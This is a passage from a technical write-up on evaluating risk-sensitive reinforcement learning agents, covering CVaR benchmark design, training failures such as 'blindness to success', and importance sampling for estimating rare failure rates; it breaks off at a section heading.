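At α = 0.1, SHORTCUT's average damage is 1 point and its tail damage is 10, while taking the detour loses 2 points, so a risk-sensitive agent should take the detour and a risk-neutral agent should not. If the detour lost only half a point, both agents should take it, and if it lost 20 points, neither should. A risk-sensitive agent could still score a higher CVaR than a risk-neutral one in either of those environments, but only because it had learned its task better.

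Evaluators also need to know the event's probability and severity. They can then calculate the true CVaR of each route and check both the agent's choice and their own estimates against it.

### Why deterministic tasks show no benefit

In a deterministic environment with a fixed starting state, a policy that makes no random choices earns the same return in every episode. Its mean and its CVaR at every level equal that return, so the policy with the highest mean also has the highest CVaR. A randomized policy cannot do better on either measure, because it only mixes returns that deterministic policies could earn. Such an environment therefore has no trade-off between average and tail performance.

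In the standard robot-control tasks in the MuJoCo simulator, little about the environment varies between episodes apart from the robot's starting position. Returns differ mostly because the robot sometimes stumbles. Stumbling less raises both the CVaR and the mean return, so risk-neutral training also rewards it.

Results on deterministic tasks are weak evidence of how an agent copes with randomness. In *One Risk to Rule Them All*, Rigter, Lacerda and Hawes (2022) compared methods that learn from a fixed dataset, using the original MuJoCo tasks and versions with random forces pushing the robot. On one dataset for Hopper, a one-legged robot, the risk-neutral method IQL averaged 94.7 on a scale where 100 is roughly expert performance. On the corresponding dataset with moderate random forces, IQL's CVaR at 0.1 was −0.6, while that of their own risk-averse method, 1R2R, was 43.9. They concluded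 that researchers should not rely on deterministic benchmarks.

But random forces alone don't guarantee a useful test. An agent that falls ends the episode and loses all later reward, so the average damage is already large. In terms of the inequality, the reward given up to stay upright is often less than both kinds of damage. On Rigter and colleagues' datasets that mix medium and expert behaviour, several risk-neutral methods had a higher CVaR than 1R2R. With moderate forces on the two-legged Walker2D, the risk-neutral method CQL scored 72.3 and 1R2R scored 34.8.

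### The Guarded Maze

The maze in which a guard may charge a fee for the shortest route resembles SHORTCUT and DETOUR much more closely. Greenberg and colleagues built it on an 8 × 8 square. The agent starts at a random point in the lower-left quarter and moves one unit at a time, with a little random error in each direction. It earns 16 points for reaching the target and loses one point per step for the first 32 steps, although an episode can last 160.

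The short path crosses the guarded zone, where a guard is present in 20% of episodes and charges an exponentially distributed fee averaging 32 points. The agent cannot see whether the guard is there. The expected fee is 0.2 × 32 = 6.4 points. A fee exceeds $f$ with probability $0.2\,e^{-f/32}$, which equals 0.05 at $f = 32 \ln 4 \approx 44$. Because the fee is exponentially distributed, fees above any threshold exceed it by 32 points on average. The highest 5%, which determine CVaR at α = 0.05, therefore average about 44 + 32 = 76 points.

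The test results make it possible to work out the price of the long path:

| Agent | What it learned | Mean | CVaR at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk-neutral policy gradient | Short path | 4 | −63 |
| Standard CVaR policy gradient | Never reaches the target | −32 | −32 |
| CeSoR, Greenberg and colleagues' method | Long path | 2 | −7 |

The short path returns 4 on average after an expected penalty of 6.4, so it returns about 10.4 when there is no guard. The long path returns 2 on average, about 8.4 less than that, because it takes more steps. This difference lies between the average penalty of 6.4 and the tail penalty of 76, as it should. Subtracting 76 from 10.4 gives a predicted CVaR of −66 for the short path, close to the measured −63.

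The short path's mean is only two points higher than the long path's, but its CVaR at α = 0.05 is 56 points lower. If variation in step counts is ignored, the long path has the higher CVaR at every α below about 0.76, so an agent needs only mild risk aversion to prefer it. The maze is therefore a lenient test of the objective, although the long path is hard to learn.

The middle row of the table shows that judging agents by CVaR alone can be misleading. An agent that never reaches the target loses the maximum of 32 points for its steps and earns nothing. Its CVaR is still 31 points higher than the risk-neutral agent's, so it looks successful in the usual comparison with a risk-neutral baseline. This is possible because the total step penalty is capped. Without the cap, wandering for 160 steps would return −160, far below the short path's CVaR.

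### Blindness to success

The standard CVaR agent failed because its training data never included the behaviour it needed to learn. At each training step, its algorithm runs 400 episodes and keeps only the 20 with the lowest returns (the worst 5%). It then makes the actions in those episodes less likely, in proportion to how far each episode's return lies below the batch's 5% quantile.

Early in training, about 70% of episodes reached the target by the short path and about 10% by the long one. Some of the short-path episodes incurred a large penalty from a guard and ended up among the worst 20, so the agent correctly learned to avoid the guarded zone. As it did, the share of long-path episodes rose to as much as half of a batch. But those episodes had good returns, so none of them ever appeared among the worst 20, and the algorithm discarded hundreds of examples of the right behaviour. Greenberg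 and colleagues call this blindness to success.

After about ten training steps, in most batches, the agent reached neither the guard nor the target in any of the worst 20 episodes. These episodes all returned −32, so the 5% quantile was also −32, and every episode's distance below it was zero. The algorithm then had nothing to learn from, and the policy stopped improving.

Greenberg and colleagues proved that waiting longer does not help. Suppose that a fraction β of a policy's episodes share the same lowest return, with β greater than α. To escape, a batch of $N$ episodes must contain so few of them that they no longer fill the worst α-fraction. The chance that this happens at least once in $n$ training steps is at most

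$$n\,e^{-2N(\beta-\alpha)^2} .$$

With batches of 400, α = 0.05 and β = 0.25, a batch has 100 such episodes on average and would need to have fewer than 20. Even over a million training steps, the bound is below one in ten million. In the maze, β was as high as 0.9. Earlier convergence proofs for this type of algorithm do not cover the problem because they assume continuous returns, which rules out a group of episodes with exactly the same score.

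CeSoR avoids this problem with two changes to training. It starts with α = 1, so that the algorithm learns from all episodes, and lowers α to 0.05 over the first 80% of training. It also makes guards more frequent and their penalties larger in most training episodes, so that the short path scores poorly even while α is high. Neither change was enough alone, because the agent learned the short path with only the gradual α and still did not learn the long one with only the harsher guards. Starting from a trained risk-neutral policy did not help the standard algorithm either, since that policy already took the short path.

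Distributional agents had similar trouble. In the same maze, an agent that learned the quantiles of its return and used CVaR both in training and when choosing actions had a mean and CVaR of −32, the same as the standard CVaR agent. Using CVaR only when choosing actions gave a mean of −32 and a CVaR of −39.

A risk-sensitive agent can therefore perform poorly because its training failed, in which case the result is not evidence about whether CVaR was the right objective. The maze helps evaluators distinguish a training failure from a poor choice of objective, because they can count the episodes in which the agent took the short path, took the long path or never reached the goal. These counts explain far more than the returns do.

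### Penalties at every risky step

In *Risk-Averse Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Armengol Urpí, Curi and Krause (2021) added a hazard to an existing task in which a car starts from rest and has to travel 2.5 units along a straight track. The car loses 10 points per time step and earns 370 for reaching the goal. Whenever its speed is above 1, it loses another 25 points with probability 0.2, to represent a crash or a speeding fine.

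The task is simple enough to solve by hand. At full acceleration, the car arrives after 23 steps, 12 of which begin above the speed limit. Without penalties, its return would be 370 − 230 = 140. Each of those 12 steps has a 0.2 probability of a 25-point penalty, which lowers the mean return by 12 × 0.2 × 25 = 60, to 80. In the worst tenth of episodes, the car incurs about five penalties, and its CVaR is about 16. These values are close to the mean of 79.8 and CVaR of 15.6 that Armengol Urpí and colleagues measured for their risk-neutral agent.

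The risk-averse agent stayed below the limit, and its mean return and CVaR were both 48. This CVaR is three times the risk-neutral agent's, but a car that accelerates to exactly 1 and holds that speed needs about 30 steps and returns about 70. The agent chose the right strategy but carried it out rather slowly. Comparing agents with each other would not have revealed the shortfall of about 20 points, which is a good reason to include at least one task with a known solution.

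Armengol Urpí and colleagues then added random penalties to three MuJoCo tasks, because the original tasks were deterministic. On every time step in a risky state, the robot loses a fixed number of points with probability 0.1:

- HalfCheetah loses 70 points for running faster than a set speed, in episodes of 200 steps.
- Walker2D loses 30 points for leaning too far, in episodes of up to 500 steps.
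- Hopper loses 50 points for leaning too far, also in episodes of up to 500 steps.

HalfCheetah's penalty is meant to model the "rare but catastrophic event of the robot breaking", but it is common over a whole episode. A robot that runs too fast for 22 steps has a 90% chance of at least one penalty. If it runs too fast for all 200 steps, it will receive about 20 penalties and keep running after each one.

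With so many chances for a penalty, good and bad luck largely cancel out. The average damage over 200 risky steps is 1,400 points, and the tail damage at α = 0.1 is about 1,900. The tail damage is therefore about 1.4 times the average, compared with 10 times for SHORTCUT. Running fast for the whole episode has a better mean but a worse CVaR than slowing down only in the narrow range where slowing down reduces the reward before penalties by 1,400 to 1,900 points.

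The results are consistent with this. On the HalfCheetah dataset from an expert policy, the risk-neutral agent also slowed down. Its CVaR was 556 and the risk-averse agent's was 595, a difference much smaller than the variation between training runs. On the dataset from a medium-quality policy, the agents behaved differently. The risk-averse agent had a much higher CVaR than the risk-neutral agent (214 against 66) and only a slightly lower mean (331 against 341), which is the pattern a good test of risk aversion should produce.

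The Walker2D results are harder to interpret. On the medium dataset, the risk-averse agent's CVaR was 720 points higher than the risk-neutral agent's, but its mean was also 974 points higher. The risk-neutral robot stayed upright for only 249 steps on average, compared with 397 for the risk-averse one. A general failure by the risk-neutral agent to learn to walk could explain the whole difference in CVaR.

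### Randomness without a catastrophe

The currency and HIV-treatment tasks of Rigter and colleagues have no separate catastrophic event. In the currency task, the agent must convert 100 units of one currency into another before a deadline, while the exchange rate moves randomly. The agent can convert at the current rate or wait for a better one. In the HIV task, the agent chooses doses of two drugs whose effectiveness varies randomly at each step. The reward depends on the patient's health, with a deduction for side effects.

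The currency task separates the two objectives well. 1R2R had a mean of 78.8 and a CVaR at 0.1 of 64.0. When Rigter and colleagues removed only the risk-averse part of the method, the mean rose to 99.7 and the CVaR fell to 31.4. Risk aversion thus lowered the overall mean by about 21 points and raised the mean of the worst tenth of episodes by about 33.

The HIV task showed no such trade-off. RAMBO, a risk-neutral method, had a mean of 73.3 and a CVaR of 52.5, nearly the same as 1R2R's 73.5 and 53.9. CVaR was still informative, since another risk-neutral method had almost as high a mean (70.5) but a CVaR of only 35.8. But the best treatment policy for the average patient may also be about the best for unlucky patients. If so, the task cannot test whether an agent will give up average reward for safety.

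Neither task has a catastrophe probability that an evaluator could report or vary. Both are useful for testing how well an agent handles ordinary bad luck, but the results do not carry over to one-in-a-thousand disasters.

### Rarer events

The other two tasks of Greenberg and colleagues have less frequent hazards. In the driving task, the car ahead brakes hard in about 3.9% of episodes, and the agent sees that car with a delay of 0.7 seconds. The agent earns more reward by following closely but loses five points for every time step in which the two cars overlap. CeSoR kept a larger gap and avoided the occasional collisions of the risk-neutral agent, reducing the CVaR cost at α = 0.01 by 28%. The standard CVaR agent did worse on CVaR than the risk-neutral one.

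The evaluator knows the probability of the hazard but has to estimate the probability of the catastrophe, which also depends on how the agent behaves. For example, the collision rate depends on both how often the car ahead brakes and the gap the agent keeps.

The server task simulates an hour of user requests. On average, one episode in 72 (about 1.4%) contains a sudden surge that doubles the arrival rate. A new server takes two minutes to start, by which time a queue has formed. The agent loses one point for each second a request waits and two points for each second a server runs. Keeping one spare server running for the whole hour therefore loses the agent 7,200 points.

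In the server task, the risk-neutral agent normally ran four servers, CeSoR five and the standard CVaR agent eight. CeSoR's CVaR cost at α = 0.01 was 44% lower than the risk-neutral agent's, while its average cost was 7% higher. Its CVaR cost was also 17% lower than that of the standard CVaR agent, which ran eight servers all day to guard against an event that happens every third day. The server task may be the best of the three for testing rare failures, because the hazard is infrequent and too much caution visibly raises costs.

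Bourigault and colleagues tested Tail-Influence Sampling on a family of inventory problems with disruption probabilities of 0.01, 0.04 and 0.12. An evaluator can use this range to see how results change as disruptions become rarer. Even the lowest probability is ten times the crash probability in SHORTCUT.

### Counting catastrophes

Some newer benchmarks report catastrophes directly. Trinh, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Expected Values*, tested planners that choose each action by simulating many possible futures. Standard planners of this type store an average return for each possible action, while their two new ones store a distribution and choose by its CVaR. They used five environments in which the best action for the mean differs from the best for CVaR:

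- a road network where the fast roads carry a small risk of an extreme cost
- a two-stage choice between a safe reward and a gamble for treasure
- a grid where wind can blow the agent off a cliff beside the short route
- a repeated betting game in which large bets can lead to bankruptcy
- a version of the Guarded Maze.

Trinh and colleagues supplement CVaR with a "catastrophic count", the number of test rollouts that contain the environment's worst kind of event, such as a bankruptcy or a fall from the cliff. They found that the new planners had fewer catastrophes and better lower tails, while the standard planners remained competitive on the mean.

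A catastrophe rate with a confidence interval is preferable to a count, which means little without the number of rollouts. Counting catastrophes also works better for cliffs than for guards. In Greenberg and colleagues' version of the maze, the fee varies so much that almost a quarter of guards charge less than the 8.4 points lost by taking the long path. Counting every meeting with a guard as a catastrophe would therefore include many episodes in which the short path was still the better choice.

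For environments small enough to solve exactly, Trinh and colleagues also compare each planner's estimate with the true dynamic CVaR. Their test rollouts, however, measure static CVaR, and a planner can match the true dynamic value without achieving the best static CVaR. Evaluators who want an exact reference value for test rollouts need to calculate the static CVaR.

### How rare the events are

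The table compares the environments whose event rates are known. The third column gives the chance that an agent that takes no precautions encounters the hazard during an episode.

| Environment | Stated probability | Chance per episode | Severity | Price of avoidance | Is the true CVaR computable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHORTCUT and DETOUR | 0.001 per episode | 0.1% | 1,000 points | 2 points | Yes |
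| Guarded Maze | 0.2 per episode | 20% | 32 points on average | About 8 points | Nearly; only step counts need simulation |
| Car on a track | 0.2 per step above the limit | 93% | 25 points each time | About 70 points | Yes |
| HalfCheetah | 0.1 per step above the limit | Over 90% after 22 such steps | 70 points each time | Slower running | No |
| Driving | 0.002 per decision of the car ahead | 3.9% | 5 points per step of overlap | A larger gap | No |
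| Servers | 1 in 259,200 per second | 1.4% | Depends on the queue | 7,200 points per spare server | No |

Where the table says "no", evaluators can still estimate CVaR by simulation, but they have no exact value to check the estimate against.

Papers on risk-sensitive agents often cite rare disasters as motivation, but many of the test events in the table are common. The car that ignores the speed limit is penalized at least once in 93% of episodes. Trinh and colleagues describe the short path in their maze as having a high risk of a severe penalty. The driving and server hazards are much less frequent, but none of the published tasks in the table has a hazard as rare as one in a thousand episodes.

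Benchmark designers can reasonably answer that experiments need fewer episodes when the events are common. Fourteen crossings of the Guarded Maze give a 95% chance of meeting a guard, whereas it takes 2,995 rollouts of SHORTCUT to have the same chance of a crash. By the standard-error formula for CVaR, 100 crossings are enough to estimate the short path's CVaR to within about 20 points and so distinguish it from the long path's. Training also takes fewer episodes. Greenberg and colleagues trained each maze agent on 250 batches of 400 episodes. In those 100,000 episodes, an agent that always crossed the guarded zone would meet about 20,000 guards, while one that always took SHORTCUT would crash about 100 times.

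The answer is convincing for research on objectives and training algorithms. It is reasonable to test whether an agent will give up some return for safety once it has learned the odds, and a guard that appears in one episode in five is frequent enough for that test. Researchers discovered blindness to success in such an environment.

Results from the Guarded Maze are less convincing as support for claims about rare disasters, because an agent that has met thousands of guards can easily learn that they exist. The tails also differ. In the Guarded Maze, the worst 5% of short-path episodes all involve a guard, whereas 99% of the worst tenth of returns in SHORTCUT are ordinary. A method that works when the whole tail consists of disasters may not work when disasters make up 1% of it.

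### Making the event rarer in steps

A researcher can measure how far a method's success extends by lowering $p$ in steps and raising the severity $D$ to keep $pD$ the same. For the choice between SHORTCUT and DETOUR, $pD$ is 1 point:

| p | Severity | Mean of SHORTCUT | CVaR at 0.1 | Crashes in 100,000 training episodes | Chance of no crash in 1,000 test rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 9 | 0 | 5,000 | Almost 0 |
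| 0.01 | 100 | 9 | 0 | 1,000 | 0.004% |
| 0.001 | 1,000 | 9 | 0 | 100 | 37% |
| 0.0001 | 10,000 | 9 | 0 | 10 | 90% |

DETOUR's mean and CVaR are 8 at every catastrophe probability, so the right choice for each objective never changes. A CVaR-trained agent that takes the detour at a probability of 0.05 should still take it at 0.0001, but it may switch to the shortcut because it has fewer catastrophes to learn from. The probability at which the agent switches, for a given training budget, is a more useful result than a high CVaR at any single probability.

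Lowering $p$ without raising $D$ would not work. At $p$ = 0.0001 and $D$ = 1,000, SHORTCUT's CVaR at 0.1 is 9, higher than DETOUR's 8, so an agent trained on that measure should take the shortcut. The steps should also start with $p$ below α. Once $p$ exceeds α, the tail contains only some of the disasters, and CVaR changes with $p$ even if $pD$ stays constant.

Evaluators can use the same steps to test their own measurements. They can see which route the agent takes, and if it always takes the same one, they can look up the true CVaR. If the agent takes SHORTCUT at $p$ = 0.0001 and 1,000 test rollouts give a CVaR of 10, both the training and the evaluation have failed, but the agent would look excellent to evaluators who didn't know the true CVaR.

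A risk-neutral agent trained at every step serves as a control. It should take the shortcut each time, because the shortcut's mean return stays at 9 and the other route's stays at 8. If it changes route, something other than rarity is affecting the training. The most likely cause is the size of the penalty, since a loss of 10,000 points among ordinary returns of 10 can destabilise a neural network, and some algorithms clip large rewards before learning from them.

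To check for this, the researcher can run a second series that keeps the severity at 1,000 and reduces both $p$ and the number of points lost by taking the detour. At $p$ = 0.0001, the detour would lose 0.2 points. SHORTCUT would then have a mean of 9.9 and a CVaR of 9, and DETOUR would return 9.8, so the better choice would still depend on the objective. This series also has a drawback, because the agent has to detect a difference of 0.2 points. An agent that fails at the same probability in both series has most likely seen too few disasters.

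The Guarded Maze is easy to adapt to rarer catastrophes, since the guard's probability and average fee are adjustable. With guards in 5%, 0.5% and 0.05% of episodes and average fees of 128, 1,280 and 12,800 points, the expected fee stays at 6.4. The short path's mean return stays at about 4 and its CVaR at 0.05 at about −118. The long path is unaffected. In 100,000 training episodes, an agent that always took the short path would meet about 5,000, 500 and 50 guards.

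## Estimating rare failures with fewer rollouts

Plain Monte Carlo takes about 100,000 rollouts to measure SHORTCUT's crash rate to within 10%, and only about 100 of those rollouts end in a crash. An evaluator who controls the simulator can run more of the rollouts under dangerous conditions and then correct the estimate for this oversampling.

### Importance sampling on an icy road

Suppose SHORTCUT crashes only on ice. Ice covers the road on 1% of trips and the policy crashes on 10% of those, so its crash probability is 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001, as before. An evaluator who can set the weather puts ice on half of the test rollouts. Ice is then 50 times too common, so each icy rollout gets a weight of 0.01/0.5 = 0.02. Each dry rollout gets a weight of 0.99/0.5 = 1.98.

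In 1,000 such rollouts, about 500 are icy and about 50 of those end in a crash. The crashes have a total weight of 50 × 0.02 = 1, and dividing by 1,000 gives the correct rate of 0.001.

This is importance sampling. In general, let $P(x)$ be the probability of condition $x$ in the environment, $S(x)$ its probability under the evaluator's sampler, and $f(x)$ the chance that the agent fails in that condition. Each rollout gets the weight $P(x)/S(x)$, and the estimate is the total weight of the failed rollouts divided by $n$. Its expected value is

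$$\sum_x S(x)\,\frac{P(x)}{S(x)}\,f(x) = \sum_x P(x)\,f(x) = p ,$$

so it is unbiased for any sampler that gives a positive probability to every condition in which the agent can fail. The choice of sampler affects the variance, which is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sum_x \frac{P(x)^2 f(x)}{S(x)} - p^2\right).$$

When half of the 1,000 rollouts include ice, the standard error is 0.00014. Plain Monte Carlo has a standard error of 0.001 with the same number of rollouts and would need about 53,000 to match this precision. Including ice in every rollout would reduce the error to 0.00009 if ice were the only danger.

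### Failures the sampler neglects

Now suppose that low sun causes half of the crashes. Icy trips and trips into a low sun each make up a separate 1% of all trips, and the policy crashes on 5% of each, so the crash probability is still 0.001. The evaluator suspects only ice, makes 99% of the rollouts icy, and draws the other 1% from all remaining conditions in their usual proportions.

Of 1,000 rollouts, about 990 are icy and 50 of them crash, each with a weight of about 0.01. These crashes give an estimate of 0.0005, half the true rate, with an apparent standard error of 0.00007. The ten or so other rollouts have a weight of 99 each, but there is only a 0.5% chance that at least one of them ends in a low-sun crash. About 199 evaluators in 200 would therefore report this estimate, with a narrow confidence interval that excludes the true rate. The remaining evaluator would see one low-sun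 crash, which adds 99/1,000 to the estimate, and would report a crash rate of about 10%.

These results average out to 0.001, so the estimate is unbiased, but a single evaluation can still be far off. The true variance is about 50 times that of plain Monte Carlo. The evaluator cannot detect this from the sample, just as the bootstrap cannot reveal a catastrophe that is missing from the sample.

A partial remedy is to draw a fixed share δ of the rollouts from the environment's own distribution. Then $S(x)$ is at least $\delta P(x)$, no weight exceeds 1/δ, and the variance is at most about 1/δ times that of plain Monte Carlo. With δ = 1/2, the variance is at most about double that of plain Monte Carlo, even if the other half of the rollouts come from a badly chosen distribution.

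When an evaluation finds no failures, δ also limits how tightly it can bound the failure rate. If the agent's failures all lie in conditions that the sampler neglects, only the δn ordinary rollouts sample those conditions at their normal frequency, so the rule of three gives an upper bound of 3/(δn). With δ = 1/2, that is twice the bound from n ordinary rollouts. Importance sampling can therefore greatly reduce the rollouts needed to measure failures in the conditions the evaluator expects, but not those needed to bound the failure rate elsewhere.

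Neglected failures are also a problem in systems much simpler than a trained agent. *When Machine Learning Meets Importance Sampling* (Zhao and Chen, 2025) discusses a queue in which every job passes through two servers and the rare event is an overflow. A standard sampler speeds up arrivals and slows down a server so that jobs pile up. But jobs can pile up in more than one way, and a sampler that works well for one route to overflow can produce enormous importance weights on another.

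Part of the problem is that this sampler changes the probabilities at every step, so a rollout's weight is the product of all its step weights. Fifty steps with a weight of 1.2 each give a total weight of about 9,100. Zhao and Chen avoid the product by learning a single long-run weight for each state of the queue, and they report lower errors than with the standard method.

### Learning where an agent fails

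An evaluator has to find out which conditions are dangerous for a trained agent, but a good agent fails too rarely to provide enough examples to learn from. *Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) describes an early experiment on this problem, which trained a neural network to predict the probability of failure from a given starting condition. The network learned from failures in earlier stages of the agent's own training, when the agent failed more often. It also received the stage of training and the amount of random exploration as inputs, so it could allow for the agent's improvement.

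The experiments used two simulated tasks. In Driving, the starting condition is the shape of a race track, and a failure is any collision with a wall. In Humanoid, a simulated body starts in a random standing pose, and a failure is a fall. After training on about 300,000 episodes, the median of five Humanoid agents failed once in 110,000 episodes.

The predictor can also be used just to find a failure. For Humanoid, Uesato and colleagues drew 10,000 starting poses, ran the agent from the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent fell. The median agent needed 33 episodes, compared with 110,000 for random testing. This took 6 minutes of computing time, plus 70 minutes to train the predictor, compared with 77 hours for random testing. On Driving, the median dropped from 1,000 episodes to 5.

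Retesting the agent on the starting conditions in which it failed during training takes less computation. On Humanoid, this took a median of 10,000 episodes to find a fall, but one of the five agents had learned to handle all the starting conditions in which it had failed and still failed in others.

A search of this kind proves that failures exist but doesn't measure how common they are. An agent that falls in one of 33 hand-picked poses could fall once in a thousand ordinary episodes or once in a billion, and estimating that rate requires the importance weights.

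### The square-root rule

Sampling each condition in proportion to its contribution to the failure rate, $P(x)f(x)$, gives an estimate exactly as noisy as plain Monte Carlo, as substituting into the variance formula shows. Suppose that 1% of trips are icy and 9% of those end in a crash, while only 1 in 10,000 dry trips does. Ice then accounts for 90% of all crashes, so 90% of the rollouts would be icy. The evaluator would get many icy crashes, which have tiny weights, but so few dry rollouts that the dry crashes would add a lot of noise.

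The best sampler minimises the sum of $P(x)^2 f(x)/S(x)$. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the minimum is at

$$S(x) \propto P(x)\sqrt{f(x)} .$$

In the example, the square roots are 0.3 for ice and 0.01 for dry roads, so 23% of the rollouts should be on ice. This makes the variance about six times lower than with plain Monte Carlo.

The square root arises because the starting condition does not determine the outcome. If it did, $f(x)$ would always be 0 or 1, and both rules would give the same sampler.

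Uesato and colleagues applied the rule with a predicted probability $\hat f(x)$ in place of the unknown $f(x)$:

1. Draw a starting condition from the environment's own distribution and compute $\hat f(x)$.
2. Keep the condition with probability $\sqrt{\hat f(x)}$, and otherwise draw another. This costs very little because the agent does not run.
3. Run the agent from the condition. If it fails, add $1/\sqrt{\hat f(x)}$ to a running total.
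4. At the end, divide the total by the number of rollouts and multiply by the average of $\sqrt{\hat f}$ over a large sample of ordinary starting conditions.

If a predictor overestimates every failure probability by the same factor, the sampler doesn't change, because the factor cancels. A predictor trained on weaker agents will usually predict too many failures, but it only has to get the relative danger of different conditions roughly right.

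### Failure rates and rankings

The target was an estimate within a factor of three of the true failure rate, with 95% probability:

| Episodes needed | Plain Monte Carlo | Importance sampling |
|---|---|---|
| Humanoid | 510,000 | 15,000 |
| Driving | 11,000 | 750 |

A factor of three is a loose target. An agent that fails once in 110,000 episodes would fail, on average, only four or five times in 510,000. Even to meet that target, plain Monte Carlo needed more Humanoid episodes than the agent had used in training.

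The reduction in rollouts is smaller than in the search for a single failure (34-fold instead of about 3,100-fold on Humanoid) because an accurate estimate of the failure rate requires the sampler to cover every common kind of failure. Uesato and colleagues take the accuracy of their estimates as evidence that their sampler did this. This is good evidence, but they could check the estimates only because they had also run 20 million ordinary episodes on Humanoid and 5 million on Driving. Someone who needs importance sampling will not normally have run enough episodes to make this check.

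They also tried to pick the most reliable of 50 versions of the Humanoid agent, saved at different points in training. With plain Monte Carlo, 36 of the 50 had never failed by the end of the evaluation, so those 36 could not be ranked. Importance sampling quickly identified the weak versions and led to a choice over three times less likely to fail. The last version was not the safest, so the final policy of a training run may be a poor choice.

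### When strong agents fail differently

The method assumes that an agent's remaining failures resemble those of its weaker predecessors. If the early agents fell from twisted poses but could handle a crouch that makes the final agent fall, the predictor will score that crouch as safe and the sampler will rarely select it. Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that the approach is insufficient here.

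They suggest two precautions. Their Humanoid predictor compares each pose with the most similar ones in its training data and predicts a higher risk when none is close. They also propose running plain Monte Carlo alongside importance sampling with an equal budget, and using the plain estimate if it is based on at least several failures. This rule slightly overestimates the failure rate on average, which is safer than underestimating it. But it mainly protects against wasted effort, because the evaluator must still rely on the predictor if the plain rollouts contain no failures.

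This assumption needs particular care when the evaluator compares a risk-sensitive agent with a risk-neutral one, because training on CVaR is supposed to change how the agent fails. Suppose the risk-neutral agent crashes on ice, while the risk-sensitive one drives slowly on ice but brakes so hard elsewhere that other cars hit it. An evaluator using a predictor trained on the risk-neutral agent's failures would test both agents mostly on ice, and the risk-sensitive agent would look far safer than it is. Each agent needs some ordinary rollouts and a predictor trained on its own history, or at least on failures from both agents.

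### A robot that fails 3.6 times in 10,000

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to evaluate a simulated four-legged robot, the Go2, on uneven ground. The robot fails if it falls, hits something hard, gets stuck or runs out of time. Before further training, it failed in about 3.58 of every 10,000 episodes, so plain Monte Carlo would take around 2,800 rollouts to find one failure and 280,000 to find 100.

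Their sampler acts during the episode instead of at the start. At each step, a neural network trained on earlier rollouts scores 10,000 possible bumps and hollows by how likely they are to lead to a failure. If the highest score is above a cutoff, the sampler picks the dangerous ones more often, but still spreads 1% of the probability evenly over all 10,000. It also stops favouring the dangerous ones when necessary to keep the accumulated weight within a limit.

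He and colleagues then trained a specialist policy that takes over from the original one when the network predicts a high risk. With about 120,000 rollouts per version, they estimated that this reduced the failure rate from 3.58 to 2.43 per 10,000. Lowering the risk score at which the specialist takes over reduced it to 1.47 without more training. The sampler produced many more failures than plain rollouts would have. In 681 of the paired rollouts, the original policy failed and the final version succeeded, and in 335 the reverse happened. The original policy therefore failed at least 681 times, whereas about 43 failures would be expected in the same number of plain rollouts. The final version failed at least 335 times, whereas about 18 failures would be expected.

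The sampler therefore found at least 16 times as many failures as plain Monte Carlo would have. That does not make the estimated rate 16 times as precise. An episode's weight in this evaluation is the product of up to 30 step weights, so a few heavily weighted failures could dominate the total.

He et al. also tested a real robot arm that puts a banana on a plate. They chose the banana's starting positions by importance sampling and ran 50 trials per policy. The estimated failure rate was 11.2% for the original policy (95% bootstrap interval 6.2% to 16.7%) and 3.7% for the improved system (1.3% to 6.6%).

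The reported effective sample size for the 50 trials is 12.44. This standard diagnostic is the squared total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. It equals the number of trials when all weights are the same and drops as they become more unequal. Failure rates can still be less uncertain than they would be after 12 plain trials. For the original policy, the bootstrap interval is about as narrow as one from 140 plain trials, because most of the sampling effort went into risky positions with small weights. The low effective sample size is a warning about the other positions, where few trials represent much of the robot's ordinary work and one more failure could change the estimate a lot. In the low-sun example, 1,000 rollouts have an effective sample size of about 10.

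Another weakness is that the same network selects situations for training, decides when the robot should switch to its specially trained policy, and selects situations for the test. If it wrongly scores some type of terrain as safe, the robot gets little practice there, does not switch policies, and rarely faces that terrain in the evaluation. An evaluator could avoid this by training a separate predictor for the test.

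### From a failure rate to CVaR

The same weights turn a list of returns into a CVaR estimate. In the maximum formula for CVaR, each rollout's shortfall is multiplied by its weight $W_i$:

$$\widehat{\mathrm{CVaR}}_\alpha = \max_q \Big\{\, q - \frac{1}{\alpha n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} W_i\,(q - X_i)_+ \Big\}.$$

For any fixed threshold $q$, the weighted average of the shortfalls is an unbiased estimate of their true average, for the same reason as before. The sorting method for plain rollouts also works, except that the evaluator adds up weights rather than counting rollouts until the total reaches αn.

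If we rerun the first example with 1,000 rollouts, put ice on half of them and see 50 crashes, the tail at α = 0.1 has a total weight of 100. The crashes account for 1 of that weight and returns of 10 account for the other 99, so the estimate is (1 × (−990) + 99 × 10)/100 = 0, which is SHORTCUT's true CVaR. The standard error is 1.4 points, compared with 10 points for 1,000 plain rollouts.

The weights should add up to roughly n, and a total far from n suggests that the estimate is unreliable. If each of 100 rollouts has a 99% chance of ice, there is a 37% chance that all of them are icy. The total weight is then about 1, but the worst tenth alone requires a weight of 10. The formula has no maximum in that case, because the sample includes too few ordinary conditions to fill the worst tenth.

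A sampler built for the failure rate isn't the best one for CVaR, which also depends on severity. He and colleagues note that for outcomes with an element of chance, the best sampler depends on the average squared outcome in each condition. For CVaR, the outcome is the shortfall, which gives

$$S(x) \propto P(x)\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\big[(q-X)_+^2 \mid x\big]} .$$

Suppose that ice causes a 1,000-point crash with probability 0.1, and a potholed road causes 20 points of damage with probability 0.4. If both outcomes count as failures, the square-root rule oversamples potholes twice as much as ice, since √0.4 is twice √0.1. For CVaR with a threshold of 10, the corresponding values are 316 for ice and 12.6 for potholes, so the evaluator should oversample ice 25 times as much as potholes.

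The betting method also gives a guaranteed lower confidence bound on CVaR from weighted rollouts if a share δ of the rollouts is ordinary. The method needs only a limit on the weighted shortfalls, and no weighted shortfall can then exceed the largest possible shortfall divided by δ.

### Restarting the simulator from any state

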